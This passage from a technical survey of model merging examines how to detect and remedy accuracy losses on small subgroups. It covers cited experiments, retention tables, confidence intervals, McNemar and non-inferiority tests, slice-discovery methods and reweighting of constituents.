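Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging could improve a model's general ability. For each of four base models, they took 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of 2 to 12 of them with six methods, and evaluated the results on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced gains. These were usually under 1% on average, but merging all 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B raised average accuracy by 1.56 points,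 from 56.9%.

For each base model, they also compared task arithmetic with the fine-tuned checkpoint that had the highest average over all 16 benchmarks. This checkpoint was the reference for every merge of that base model, even merges that did not include it. Merging all 12 checkpoints beat the reference by 0.82 to 1.72 points for three base models and fell 0.58 points short for the fourth.

This is a reasonable test for someone who wants the best all-round model, but it can't detect the losses in the three-group example. B has higher overall accuracy than A, so it would be the reference. The merged model beats B overall and would count as a success. The comparison would not show that the merged model trails B by 13 points on law, and it would leave out A's skill with the dialect.

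The score reported for the best individual checkpoint also seems to be wrong. In the same table, 9 of the 12 Qwen3-4B checkpoints and 8 of the 12 Qwen3-8B checkpoints score higher than the reported best, which is impossible if all the scores are averages over the same benchmarks. For both models, the reported best is also below the base model's score. The claim that merging beats the best checkpoint is therefore doubtful for these two models, although the gains over the base model don't depend on this score.

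### Comparing behaviour with internal representations

In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) compared each merged model with both of its constituents. They used five methods to merge a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction-following model with a mathematics model and, separately, with a coding model. For each subtask of several benchmarks, they recorded whether the merged model did better than both constituents, worse than both, or in between.

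Most scores were between those of the two constituents or below both. We would expect dilution to produce a score between the two, so a score below both suggests that merging did further damage. TIES, and DARE followed by TIES, often produced scores below both. The best method was spherical interpolation, which moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line.

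Sigrist and Waldis also examined the models' internal representations by training simple classifiers on the output of the last layer to predict linguistic properties of the text, using more than 160 tasks. A classifier does well if the layer contains the relevant information in an accessible form. On these tasks, merged models often did better than both constituents, especially on word and sentence structure, and especially when one constituent was the mathematics model.

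The two evaluations' results for the same merges were only weakly correlated. Even for word and sentence structure, where the correlations were strongest, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, and these figures are imprecise because there were so few models. In both evaluations, simpler merging methods tended to do better than more complex ones.

Testing a merged model's internal representations can't replace testing its answers on a subgroup, because the model might still represent the features of a dialect but no longer use them to answer a question. If the answers have become worse while the internal information is intact, a later step is more likely to be at fault, which could help explain the loss.

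### Four specialists in *Altair-Nidhogg*

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) published the closest example of the full check. They evaluated 156 models derived from Laya, a small network with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They compared merged models with specialists, jointly fine-tuned models and prediction ensembles on the same test items.

They first made a plain fine-tune of Laya on 2,818 generated examples, then trained specialists on the same examples plus some of one particular kind. Four of the specialists learned measurable skills:

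- choosing an option by its description when its name is misleading
- sorting requests to a human resources (HR) department
- ignoring an instruction inserted in the text that names a wrong answer
- handling texts padded with irrelevant words

These skills are closer to subgroups than the broad categories in *MergeBench* are, because each concerns a recognisable type of input.

The table gives general accuracy on 743 items that don't specifically test these skills, and average retention over the four skills. Retention here is measured against the plain fine-tune instead of the base model.

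| Model | General accuracy (%) | Mean retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tune | 92.6 | 0 |
| The four specialists, mean | 93.0 | 100 |
| Uniform average of the specialists | 94.3 | 52 |
| Sum of their full updates | 83.6 | 42 |
| TIES | 94.1 | 64 |
| Ensemble, mean of probabilities | 94.6 | 28 |
| Ensemble, most confident member | 95.0 | 54 |
| Joint fine-tuning, first seed | 92.9 | 120 |
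| Joint fine-tuning, second seed | 93.5 | 116 |

Averaging the four specialists raised general accuracy by 1.7 points over the plain fine-tune but kept only 52% of the specialists' gains (95% interval: 38% to 64%). Joint fine-tuning kept more than 100%, probably because the joint model trained on every specialist's extra examples. Someone who looked only at general accuracy would still have chosen the average or one of the ensembles over either joint model.

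Retention and the gap to the specialist lead to quite different assessments of the average. The merged model's scores below are calculated from its retention and are approximate.

| Skill | Plain fine-tune | Specialist | Average | Retention | Gap to specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names | 32.7 | 82.3 | 58 | 51% | −24 |
| HR requests | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88 | 50% | −3 |
| Inserted instructions | 86.8 | 95.3 | 91 | 44% | −5 |
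| Padded texts | 66.4 | 91.5 | 82 | 62% | −10 |

The merge kept a similar share of every skill, but it lost about seven times as much on misleading names as on HR requests. It also did better than the plain fine-tune on all four skills, so only users of the specialists would be worse off with the merge.

Some of the percentages are based on very few test items. The test of inserted instructions has 106 items, and the specialist got only nine more right than the plain fine-tune. The merged model's 44% retention therefore means it kept four of those nine, and one more correct answer would have raised the figure to 56%.

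Retention fell as Khan and colleagues averaged more specialists, from 75% with two to 61% with three and 52% with four. If it had fallen in proportion to each specialist's share of the average, it would have been only 50%, 33% and 25%. Accuracy doesn't have to fall in proportion to that share. Moving the plain fine-tune halfway to a specialist gave 75% to 83% of the gain for three of the skills, but only 33% for inserted instructions.

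Adding the full updates instead of averaging them lowered general accuracy by 9 points, and DARE didn't fix this. At its usual settings, TIES kept more of the skills than plain averaging, with about the same general accuracy. A version with a larger scaling factor kept 76%, but Khan and colleagues chose it using the test items, so that figure is probably too high. Copying parts of a specialist into the plain fine-tune suggested that the skills depend mostly on the earlier layers. Copying the lower half of the encoder, the part of the model that does most of the processing, gave 78% to 100% of the gain for three skills and 44% for inserted instructions, while copying only the final decision layers gave none.

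### What the ensembles and repeated seeds add

Khan and colleagues tried three ways of combining the models' predicted probabilities, each with and without the plain fine-tune. These six ensembles kept between 26% and 54% of the gains. Taking the mean of the four specialists' probabilities kept 28%, close to the 25% weight each specialist has in that mean. Using the most confident specialist for each question kept 54%, about the same as averaging the weights, but it required running all four models.

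Khan and colleagues suggest that averaging the probabilities lets the other members outweigh the only one with a particular skill, while using the most confident member's answer can preserve that skill. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the figures. It also means that an ordinary ensemble may be too low a standard for a merge. The weight average kept nearly twice as much of the specialists' gains as the mean of the probabilities did, but still lost half of them.

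Training with a different random seed changed the results. When the researchers replaced the specialist for misleading names with two others trained the same way, mean retention ranged from 46% to 55% when they averaged the updates and from 42% to 66% when they added the full updates together. Under averaging, retention of the misleading-names skill stayed at 51% or 52%, so the variation came from the other three skills, whose specialists had not changed. The small size of the inserted-instructions test may explain part of this variation, since one item in that test moves the mean by almost 3 points.

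Another explanation is that most of the change in a specialist's weights is noise from the seed. Khan and colleagues compared changes made by the same recipe under different seeds and estimated that only about 3% of a specialist's change, measured by squared length, came from its special training. A merge therefore combines four small signals with much larger random changes, and using another seed alters the random changes for every skill. A developer who checks one merge can't assume that a second merge from the same recipes will have the same losses.

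Retraining with a different seed also gives a baseline for how many answers change. The average of the specialists disagreed with the plain fine-tune on 8.8% of decisions, while two plain fine-tunes with different seeds disagreed on 9.5%, so the merge changed no more answers than retraining would have. These figures count every changed answer, including improvements, so they don't give the rate of negative flips.

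A reported barrier depends on the formula used to calculate it. Khan and colleagues found a barrier of 6.8 points in the skill of handling misleading names, on the line from the plain fine-tune to the specialist for that skill. They subtracted the lowest score among the models between the two ends from the mean score of the ends. Because the ends scored 33% and 82%, this formula would give a barrier even if accuracy rose steadily from one to the other. The halfway model scored 70.9%, well above the mean of 57.5%, so accuracy did not dip at the point where a uniform average would lie.

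Khan and colleagues wrote down ten predictions from theories of merging before running their later experiments. One held, one held partly, seven failed and one was untestable. One of the failed predictions was that merging would better preserve skills the base model was already good at, as Rahamim and colleagues had found for single facts. But they tested this prediction with only four skills, so its failure is only weak evidence against the earlier finding.

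### Tickets in mixed languages

Khan and colleagues tested the models on 156 support tickets in Hinglish, Arabizi and Spanglish, which mix Hindi, Arabic or Spanish with English or with Latin letters. None of the models had trained on such tickets, so they test whether merging damages an ability outside the models' special training. The plain fine-tune sorted 96.2% of the tickets correctly.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change from plain fine-tune (points) |
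|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 96.8 | +0.6 |
| Uniform average | 95.5 | −0.6 |
| TIES | 93.6 | −2.6 |
| Sum of full updates | 89.1 | −7.1 |
| Sum after DARE, dropping 50% | 88.5 | −7.7 |
| Joint fine-tuning, first seed | 93.6 | −2.6 |
| Prediction ensemble | 96.2 | 0.0 |

The average lost one ticket compared with the plain fine-tune and two compared with the best specialist, so there is no sign of a hidden loss. The sums of full updates lost 11 or 12 tickets, but their general accuracy also fell by about 9 points or more, which would have revealed the problem. TIES is the only merge in the table that combines higher general accuracy with a noticeable drop on these tickets, but the drop is just four tickets, and one of the joint models had the same score.

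The evidence comes from one small network and from generated texts that a language model labelled. The specialists also shared most of their training examples, so merging may do more damage to specialists with less in common. Building a merge took seconds and evaluating it took about a minute, while joint fine-tuning took up to half an hour. Joint fine-tuning is therefore a practical reference for a model this small. For a large language model, it may take far more compute than merging, but comparing the merge with its constituents requires only running models that the developer already has.

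## How much test data does a subgroup check need, and how can unlabelled subgroups be found?

A subgroup check can miss a real loss because it has too few test inputs or because nobody thought to list the subgroup. More inputs and paired comparisons between models help with the first problem. Finding unlisted subgroups requires searching through inputs that have no subgroup labels.

### How precise is a score on 50 inputs?

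Suppose a merged model answers 40 of 50 dialect questions correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but another 50 questions from the same source would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range that would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for small groups:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

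Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 67% to 89% for 40 correct out of 50, and from 76% to 84% for 320 correct out of 400.

If the dialect makes up 2% of inputs, collecting 400 questions in the dialect takes about 20,000 random inputs, and someone has to recognise it. Collecting questions from a place where the dialect is common, such as a regional forum, takes less work, but those questions may differ from the ones the dialect's speakers ask the model.

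Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

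### McNemar's test

Running both models on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score does. Miller expresses this with the variance of the difference between two mean scores:

$$\text{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

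The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard, and it then reduces the uncertainty.

For answers that are either right or wrong, McNemar's test from 1947 uses only the inputs where one model is right and the other is wrong. Let $b$ be the number of negative flips and $c$ the number of gains, where only the merged model is right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these inputs is like the toss of a fair coin, so $b$ and $c$ should be similar. The test statistic is

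$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the merged model has 30 negative flips and 20 gains on 200 dialect questions, its accuracy falls by 5 points and the statistic is 100/50, or 2.0. The p-value is about 0.16, which means that two equally accurate models would differ at least this much about 16% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the statistic is 10 and the p-value is about 0.002.

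The same 5-point fall is stronger evidence if the models disagree less often. With 15 negative flips and 5 gains on 200 questions, the statistic is 5.0 and the p-value is about 0.025. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 0.04. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, switches to the exact calculation below 25 disagreements.

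Pairing can reveal very small differences. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares two merging methods whose accuracy on handwritten digits differed by only 0.36 points. One method was right on 58 images that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 22, giving a p-value of 0.00007.

Paired comparison can also reduce the labelling needed. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that input doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Only the inputs on which they disagree need labels.

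Some flips happen even when the weights stay the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran one Llama model, sometimes with different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results flipped, with no sign of a real loss. They then tested compressed versions of the model. In one version, 8.7% of results flipped but accuracy hardly changed. In another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a clearly significant loss. The balance between negative flips and gains is therefore better evidence of a loss than the total number of flips.

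### Reporting flips with intervals: *RAGFlip*

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) is a good example of how to report such results, although it studies retrievers rather than merges. A retriever searches a collection of texts for passages that help answer a question. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, an older method that matches words, with newer neural retrievers.

Out of 3,452 questions, BM25 put a relevant passage in its top ten for 1,600, and a retriever called E5 did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded. Irankhah and Arif report these negative flips as 3.9% of BM25's successes, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 5.0%. They are 1.8% of all the questions, so a report of negative flips should state which total it uses.

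They also measured how many successes were lost when they slightly changed one of BM25's own settings. The two variants they tried lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600, which gives some idea of how many flips a minor change causes. The equivalent check for a merge would count how many of a constituent's successes are lost by a retrained copy of it.

### Testing many subgroups and many constituents

If a developer tests 20 subgroups and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a loss, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming independent tests and no real losses. Comparing the merged model with each of six constituents on every subgroup takes 120 tests. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result counts as a loss only if its p-value is below 0.0025.

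Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. Irankhah and Arif used it when they compared two of the new retrievers at five settings on financial questions. One difference had a p-value of 0.035, the third smallest of the five, but the corrected value was 0.11, so it was not significant.

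These corrections also make real losses harder to detect, especially in small subgroups. A false alarm usually requires only a second test, while a missed loss may affect users for months. A reasonable compromise is to screen all subgroups without a correction and then retest the suspicious ones on new inputs.

Pooling the subgroups into one test avoids the correction, but one group can then dominate the result. *HR-Merge* (2026) compares two merging methods on eight image tasks. Their disagreements split 2,620 to 1,022, with a p-value of about $10^{-159}$. Without the task of reading house numbers in photographs, the p-value was 0.063. For losses that affect a single task, Kübler and colleagues instead take the task with the largest drop relative to its uncertainty, then simulate how large the largest such drop would be by chance.

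Choosing the best of several constituents also exaggerates losses. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that this bias is strongest when there are many close competitors. In the earlier example of six equally good constituents, the bias would grow from 3.6 points to about 7 if the subgroup had 50 test inputs instead of 200. It is much smaller if one specialist is clearly ahead.

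A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the constituent on one half of the inputs and measuring the gap on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two gaps then lets every input contribute to the measurement. This procedure sometimes picks a constituent that isn't the best, which makes the loss look slightly too small. If the training data already shows which constituent is the dialect specialist, the developer can avoid this problem by naming it before the test.

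### "No loss detected" is not "loss ruled out"

A p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the merged model is as good as the constituent, because the test may have been too small to detect a loss. To rule out an unacceptable loss, the developer first sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, and then checks whether the confidence interval for the change excludes any larger loss. Medical researchers use this method to test whether a cheaper or shorter treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.8 to +3.9, so the lower dose passed.

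The table applies a 5-point margin to four invented results. It uses 90% intervals, which leave a 5% risk of error on the side that matters.

| Inputs | Negative flips | Gains | Change (points) | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Loss over 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 20 | −5.0 | −10.8 to +0.8 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 150 | 100 | −5.0 | −7.6 to −2.4 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 105 | 100 | −0.5 | −2.9 to +1.9 | No | Yes |
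| 10,000 | 1,100 | 950 | −1.5 | −2.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the merged model is almost certainly worse, but by an amount that the developer had decided to accept.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of inputs:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

Here $d$ is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two models is right, and $m$ is the margin. With the number of inputs the formula gives, the merged model has an 80% chance of passing if the two models are really equally accurate. For $d = 0.25$ and a 5-point margin, that number is 619 subgroup inputs, which takes about 31,000 random inputs to collect if the subgroup is 2% of the data. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. With $d = 0.10$ and the same 5-point margin, 248 subgroup inputs are enough.

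Singh uses the formula to test whether two models are equivalent, meaning that neither is better by more than the margin. The formula is too optimistic for this test because both ends of the interval must stay within the limits, and the chance of passing is only about 60%. It is correct for a one-sided question about losses.

Few developers run such tests. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Equal scores are also weak evidence that two models match. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, the two differed in which questions they got right.

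If the merged model has to pass in every subgroup and against every constituent, the 5% risk needs no correction for multiple tests, because an unacceptable loss in one subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing that subgroup's test. This rule also avoids having to pick a best constituent. But a merged model without any losses may fail by chance. With 20 independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% per test, and so to 82% overall, takes about 1,580 inputs per subgroup instead of 619.

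### Hidden stratification

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the subgroups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what they call hidden stratification, where a class contains distinct subgroups that the labels don't record.

Their clearest example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients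 already treated.

A radiologist found this by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. This kind of error audit depends on someone recognising a pattern, and can easily miss a rare group. Experts can instead list and label the subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one. For a merged model, an audit should start with the negative flips, since many of its other mistakes have nothing to do with merging.

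Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also searched for subgroups automatically. They grouped X-rays by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a radiologist who saw both groups might well have noticed the difference. The same method didn't separate the known subgroups well on bone X-rays.

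### Automatic slice discovery

Later slice discovery methods (a slice is a subgroup that shares some attribute) refine this idea. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content. It then groups inputs that have similar embeddings and on which the model makes similar mistakes. Finally, it uses a network pretrained to match inputs with text to search for a phrase that describes each group.

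*Domino* tested its method for finding weak slices, which are subgroups on which a model performs poorly, on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice. The method found the slice in 36% of the cases, and earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. Failing to find a weak slice is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains some of the failures by pointing out that networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task. Their embeddings may therefore not separate images from different scanners, for example, even if one scanner causes more errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) group a model's errors by concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin". They report better results than earlier methods, but their method needs a network that predicts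 such concepts before giving an answer, which most merged models don't do.

These methods look for any errors, whereas a merge check needs inputs on which the merged model does worse than a constituent. *BehaviorBox* comes closer because it compares two language models directly. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) combined an embedding of each word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave that word. They trained a small network to find recurring features in this data, and kept those where the models' probabilities clearly differed. For instance, the larger models predicted archaic spelling and vernacular better. The method also found differences between models with nearly the same overall score. But it measures how well models predict text, not whether they answer questions correctly. Tjuatja and Neubig also judged the results mostly by inspection.

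Konforti and colleagues warn that any automatic search will also find slices that are only noise. Suppose a search divides 5,000 inputs into 100 groups of 50, and each group has ten inputs on which exactly one of the two models is right. Even if the models are equally accurate, about five groups will by chance have at least eight negative flips and at most two gains, so accuracy in those groups will fall by at least 12 points. A developer should therefore search on one set of inputs and test the suspicious groups on another.

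### Difficulty bins and targeted tests

Another approach is to sort the inputs into bins by difficulty and count the negative flips in each bin. EL2N scores or the base model's confidence in the correct answer can measure difficulty. The measure should not come from the constituent being compared, because some of the inputs it barely got right were lucky guesses, and almost any other model would get many of those wrong.

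*RAGFlip* compares BM25 with a new retriever, BGE, on financial questions. BGE lost 3.6% of the cases where BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first. Where BM25 had ranked it between sixth and tenth, BGE lost 12 of 60, or 20%, with an interval of 11.8% to 31.8%. BM25's narrow successes were lost more often, but some of them may have been luck. Grouping inputs by difficulty also doesn't show what the lost inputs have in common, and no single score is likely to predict losses in every setting. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines signals that might predict negative flips when developers update a language model and, as its title says, finds none that works universally.

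If a developer already suspects a weakness, a targeted test is more direct. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that changes inputs in ways that should not affect a text classifier's decision, then checks whether the new version's decisions change more often than the old version's. It flagged 16 losses in 81 comparisons, some of them in versions that were better overall. Such tests can be run without knowing the correct answers. A language model can also write hundreds of dialect questions quickly, which helps with rare groups, but these may be more stereotyped and easier than real speech. Speakers of the dialect should check a sample, and the test should include some real questions.

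Running a large test suite on every candidate merge can take a lot of compute. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for systems that fix software bugs. The method groups test cases by how the system behaved on them, runs a few cases from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. Checking the groups in this order found the affected ones sooner than checking them in random order.

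### Looking where the models disagree

The constituents can help find unlabelled subgroups. If only one of them has learned a skill, it will often give a different answer from the others on inputs that need that skill, and these are the inputs where dilution is a risk. People can run all the constituents on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and then need to examine only those where the answers differ.

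Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 200 dialect questions, and the constituents disagree on 40% of these and 8% of everything else. The disagreements then include 80 dialect questions and 784 other inputs. Dialect questions make up 2% of the pool but 9% of the disagreements, so someone reading the disagreements is much more likely to notice them. Because these 80 questions were selected for disagreement, they don't represent the dialect as a whole, and measuring accuracy on the subgroup requires a new random sample of dialect questions.

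Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, use disagreement in a similar way for models that predict probabilities. They collect the cases where one model's prediction is much higher than the other's, and compare both predictions with the actual outcomes. Suppose one model predicts an average risk of 70% for 300 patients, the other predicts 40%, and 66% of the patients turn out to have the disease. The second model is clearly wrong about this group, even if nobody knows yet what the patients have in common, so the group is a good candidate for testing the merged model.

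A merged model can fail even where all its constituents agree, as sometimes happened in the experiments by Zaman and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A test made only of inputs on which the constituents disagree would miss these failures. Kübler and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to shorten a test by removing questions whose results never changed in ten noisy runs of the original model. Those questions accounted for 202 of the 1,864 flips that one compressed version caused.

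After merging, the developer can run the merged model on the same pool and select every input where its answer differs from that of at least one constituent. This catches every negative flip in the pool, because the merged model's wrong answer must differ from the constituent's right one. Long free-form answers are harder to compare, because two answers can differ in wording and both be right.

The pool also has to contain examples of the subgroup. If one input in 10,000 belongs to it, a random pool of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Someone has to think of groups that rare and write or collect tests for them.

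## What can be done when the check finds a loss?

A developer who finds a subgroup loss can retrain the constituents, merge them differently, or stop using one averaged model for every input. Researchers have evaluated most of these remedies only by average performance over whole tasks, so a method with good published results may not help a particular dialect or rare class.

The choice of remedy depends on the likely cause of the loss. If the merged model does much worse than the best constituent on the subgroup but shows no loss barrier there, dilution is probably the cause, and giving that constituent more weight should help. If there is a high barrier, other averages of the same constituents may also do badly, so retraining the constituents or keeping them separate makes more sense.

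### Shorter fine-tuning

Longer fine-tuning usually makes a constituent better at its own task, but it can make the merge worse. Horoi and colleagues merged their eight CLIP constituents at various points in training. TIES merges of LoRA adapters scored 66.9% after 128 steps and 50.7% after 2,048, although the constituents improved by about a point in between.

They also stop training each constituent at its own time. They measure validation accuracy every five steps, halve the learning rate after three checks without improvement, and end training once the rate is below $10^{-7}$. The table gives the merged models' accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight tasks.

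| Merge | 2,048 steps | Best common length | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average, all weights trained | 65.9 | 65.9 (2,048 steps) | 64.5 |
| TIES, all weights trained | 73.8 | 75.8 (256 steps) | 74.7 |
| Uniform average, LoRA | 60.3 | 65.4 (128 steps) | 65.6 |
| TIES, LoRA | 50.7 | 66.9 (128 steps) | 67.1 |

Early stopping helped every merge in the table except the plain average of fully fine-tuned networks. It requires either the constituents' training data or checkpoints saved during training. Horoi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish an intermediate checkpoint with each model.

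If training stops early, a constituent may not yet have learned a rare group. The image models, for example, learned many of their hardest training examples only after step 256. Early stopping can also shrink the gap that the check measures without improving the merge. Suppose a fully trained constituent scores 85% on a dialect and the merge scores 70%. If the early-stopped constituent scores 72% and the new merge still scores 70%, the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 2, but the merge is no more accurate for dialect speakers. The check should therefore compare the new merge with the original, fully trained constituents.

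### When longer training helps

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, a study at Amazon, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that the best training length for constituents depends on the merging method. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each constituent, they found the step with the lowest validation loss, then saved checkpoints at 0.25 to 5 times that number of steps.

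Uniform averaging worked best when the constituents had 25% to 75% of the training needed to reach the validation optimum, and lost 14 to 23 points when they had five times that needed amount. TIES worked best when they were trained well past the optimum, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtraining adds noise to the weights, which TIES filters out and plain averaging doesn't.

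This contradicts the finding that long training harms TIES merges. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their larger models, their higher LoRA rank (which gives each adapter more trainable weights) and their constant learning rate, but none of these is clearly the reason. Horoi and colleagues also used a constant learning rate for their language models, and their TIES merges still got worse with longer training. Higher ranks reduced the harm in their experiments, but longer training still didn't help. A developer can't assume either result will carry over to another model, and should merge checkpoints from several training lengths and compare the results.

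The safety results show why average accuracy is a poor guide to the right training length. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how often each merged model refused harmful requests, but left this refusal rate out of the average. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy of TIES merges peaked at 1.5 to 3 times the validation optimum. The refusal rate was 36% at the optimum, but fell to 27% at 1.5 times that length and 16.5% at three times. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate instead rose from 53.5% at the optimum to 68.5% at three times that length.

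### Constituents that tolerate merging

Another approach is to train constituents so that they still work after a merge moves their weights. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MergOPT*, treat the other constituents as an adversary that shifts the weights in the most harmful way. In outline, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L(\theta+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a shift that merging might cause, $\Delta$ is the set of plausible shifts, and $L$ is the constituent's loss on its own data. In merges of seven constituents, this improved results by 3.5% on average and 9.5% at most, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. But $L$ is an average over all the training data, so a group with 2% of the examples has little influence on it. Giving that group more weight in $L$ would be a natural extension.

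*DisTaC* (2025) instead repairs constituents after they are trained, using only unlabelled data. It reports that merges suffer when task vectors differ greatly in length or when constituents have low confidence in their answers. It corrects both problems by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. With low-confidence constituents, this raised accuracy from 68% to 92%. *DisTaC* recommends shrinking the longer task vectors and making the constituents overconfident before the merge, then recalibrating the merged model. Shrinking could harm a rare group if the longer task vector belongs to the specialist that the group depends on. Overconfidence could also harm the group, because Lin and colleagues found that an overconfident constituent can outweigh another that has the right answer.

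Zhang et al. (2026), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, found that learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation also affect whether separately trained networks merge well.

### Averaging weights for the worst-affected subgroup

If retraining isn't possible, the cheapest remedy is to change each constituent's share of the average. The usual goal is a high average score. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for example, searches for the coefficients that maximise average accuracy on validation data. The same kind of search can instead make the largest subgroup loss as small as possible:

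$$\max_{\alpha}\;\min_{g}\;\Big[a_{M,g}(\alpha)-\max_t a_{t,g}\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the gap to the best constituent on subgroup $g$ when the averaging weights are $\alpha$. Maximizing the lowest subgroup accuracy instead would be a worse goal if some groups are much harder than others. A group on which even the best constituent scores 40% would then largely determine the chosen weights, even if merging had not lowered accuracy on that group.

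In the earlier three-group example, the best constituent for each group scored 91% on ordinary questions, 85% on the dialect and 84% on law. The table shows the uniform average of A (the dialect specialist) and B (the law specialist), along with two invented merges.

| Share of A | Ordinary | Dialect | Law | Overall | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.3 | 64 | 79 | 91.5 | 21 (dialect) |
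| 50% | 92.0 | 70 | 71 | 91.1 | 15 (dialect) |
| 70% | 91.6 | 78 | 66 | 90.8 | 18 (law) |

Overall accuracy is highest when A's share is 30%, while the best share under the new goal is 50%. Even at 50%, dialect speakers lose 15 points. Changing the shares mostly moves the loss from one group to the other. *AutoMerge* (2026) reports a real case with models for self-driving cars. It tested two merging methods based on DARE, and neither had a single combination of averaging weight and fraction of fine-tuning changes to keep that worked well for both city and countryside scenarios.

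Using separate coefficients for different parts of the network allows finer adjustment of the merge. *CoMerge* (2026) trains 1,445 coefficients and reaches 99.5% of the specialist's performance on instruction following, compared with 86.9% for task arithmetic. But instruction following is a whole task with plenty of data. With only 200 labelled dialect questions, that many coefficients could easily fit the quirks of those questions instead of the dialect.

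*FairMerging* is one of the few methods designed for subgroups and tested on them. After reducing the target model's sensitivity, it rescales the task vectors to a common length, makes them perpendicular to each other, and chooses the merging coefficients with a fairness objective. Perpendicular task vectors presumably make it easier to adjust one task's contribution without changing another's. The method reduced disparities, but a group may still do worse than it did with its best constituent, so the merged model still needs the full check.

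### More weight for what the base model lacked

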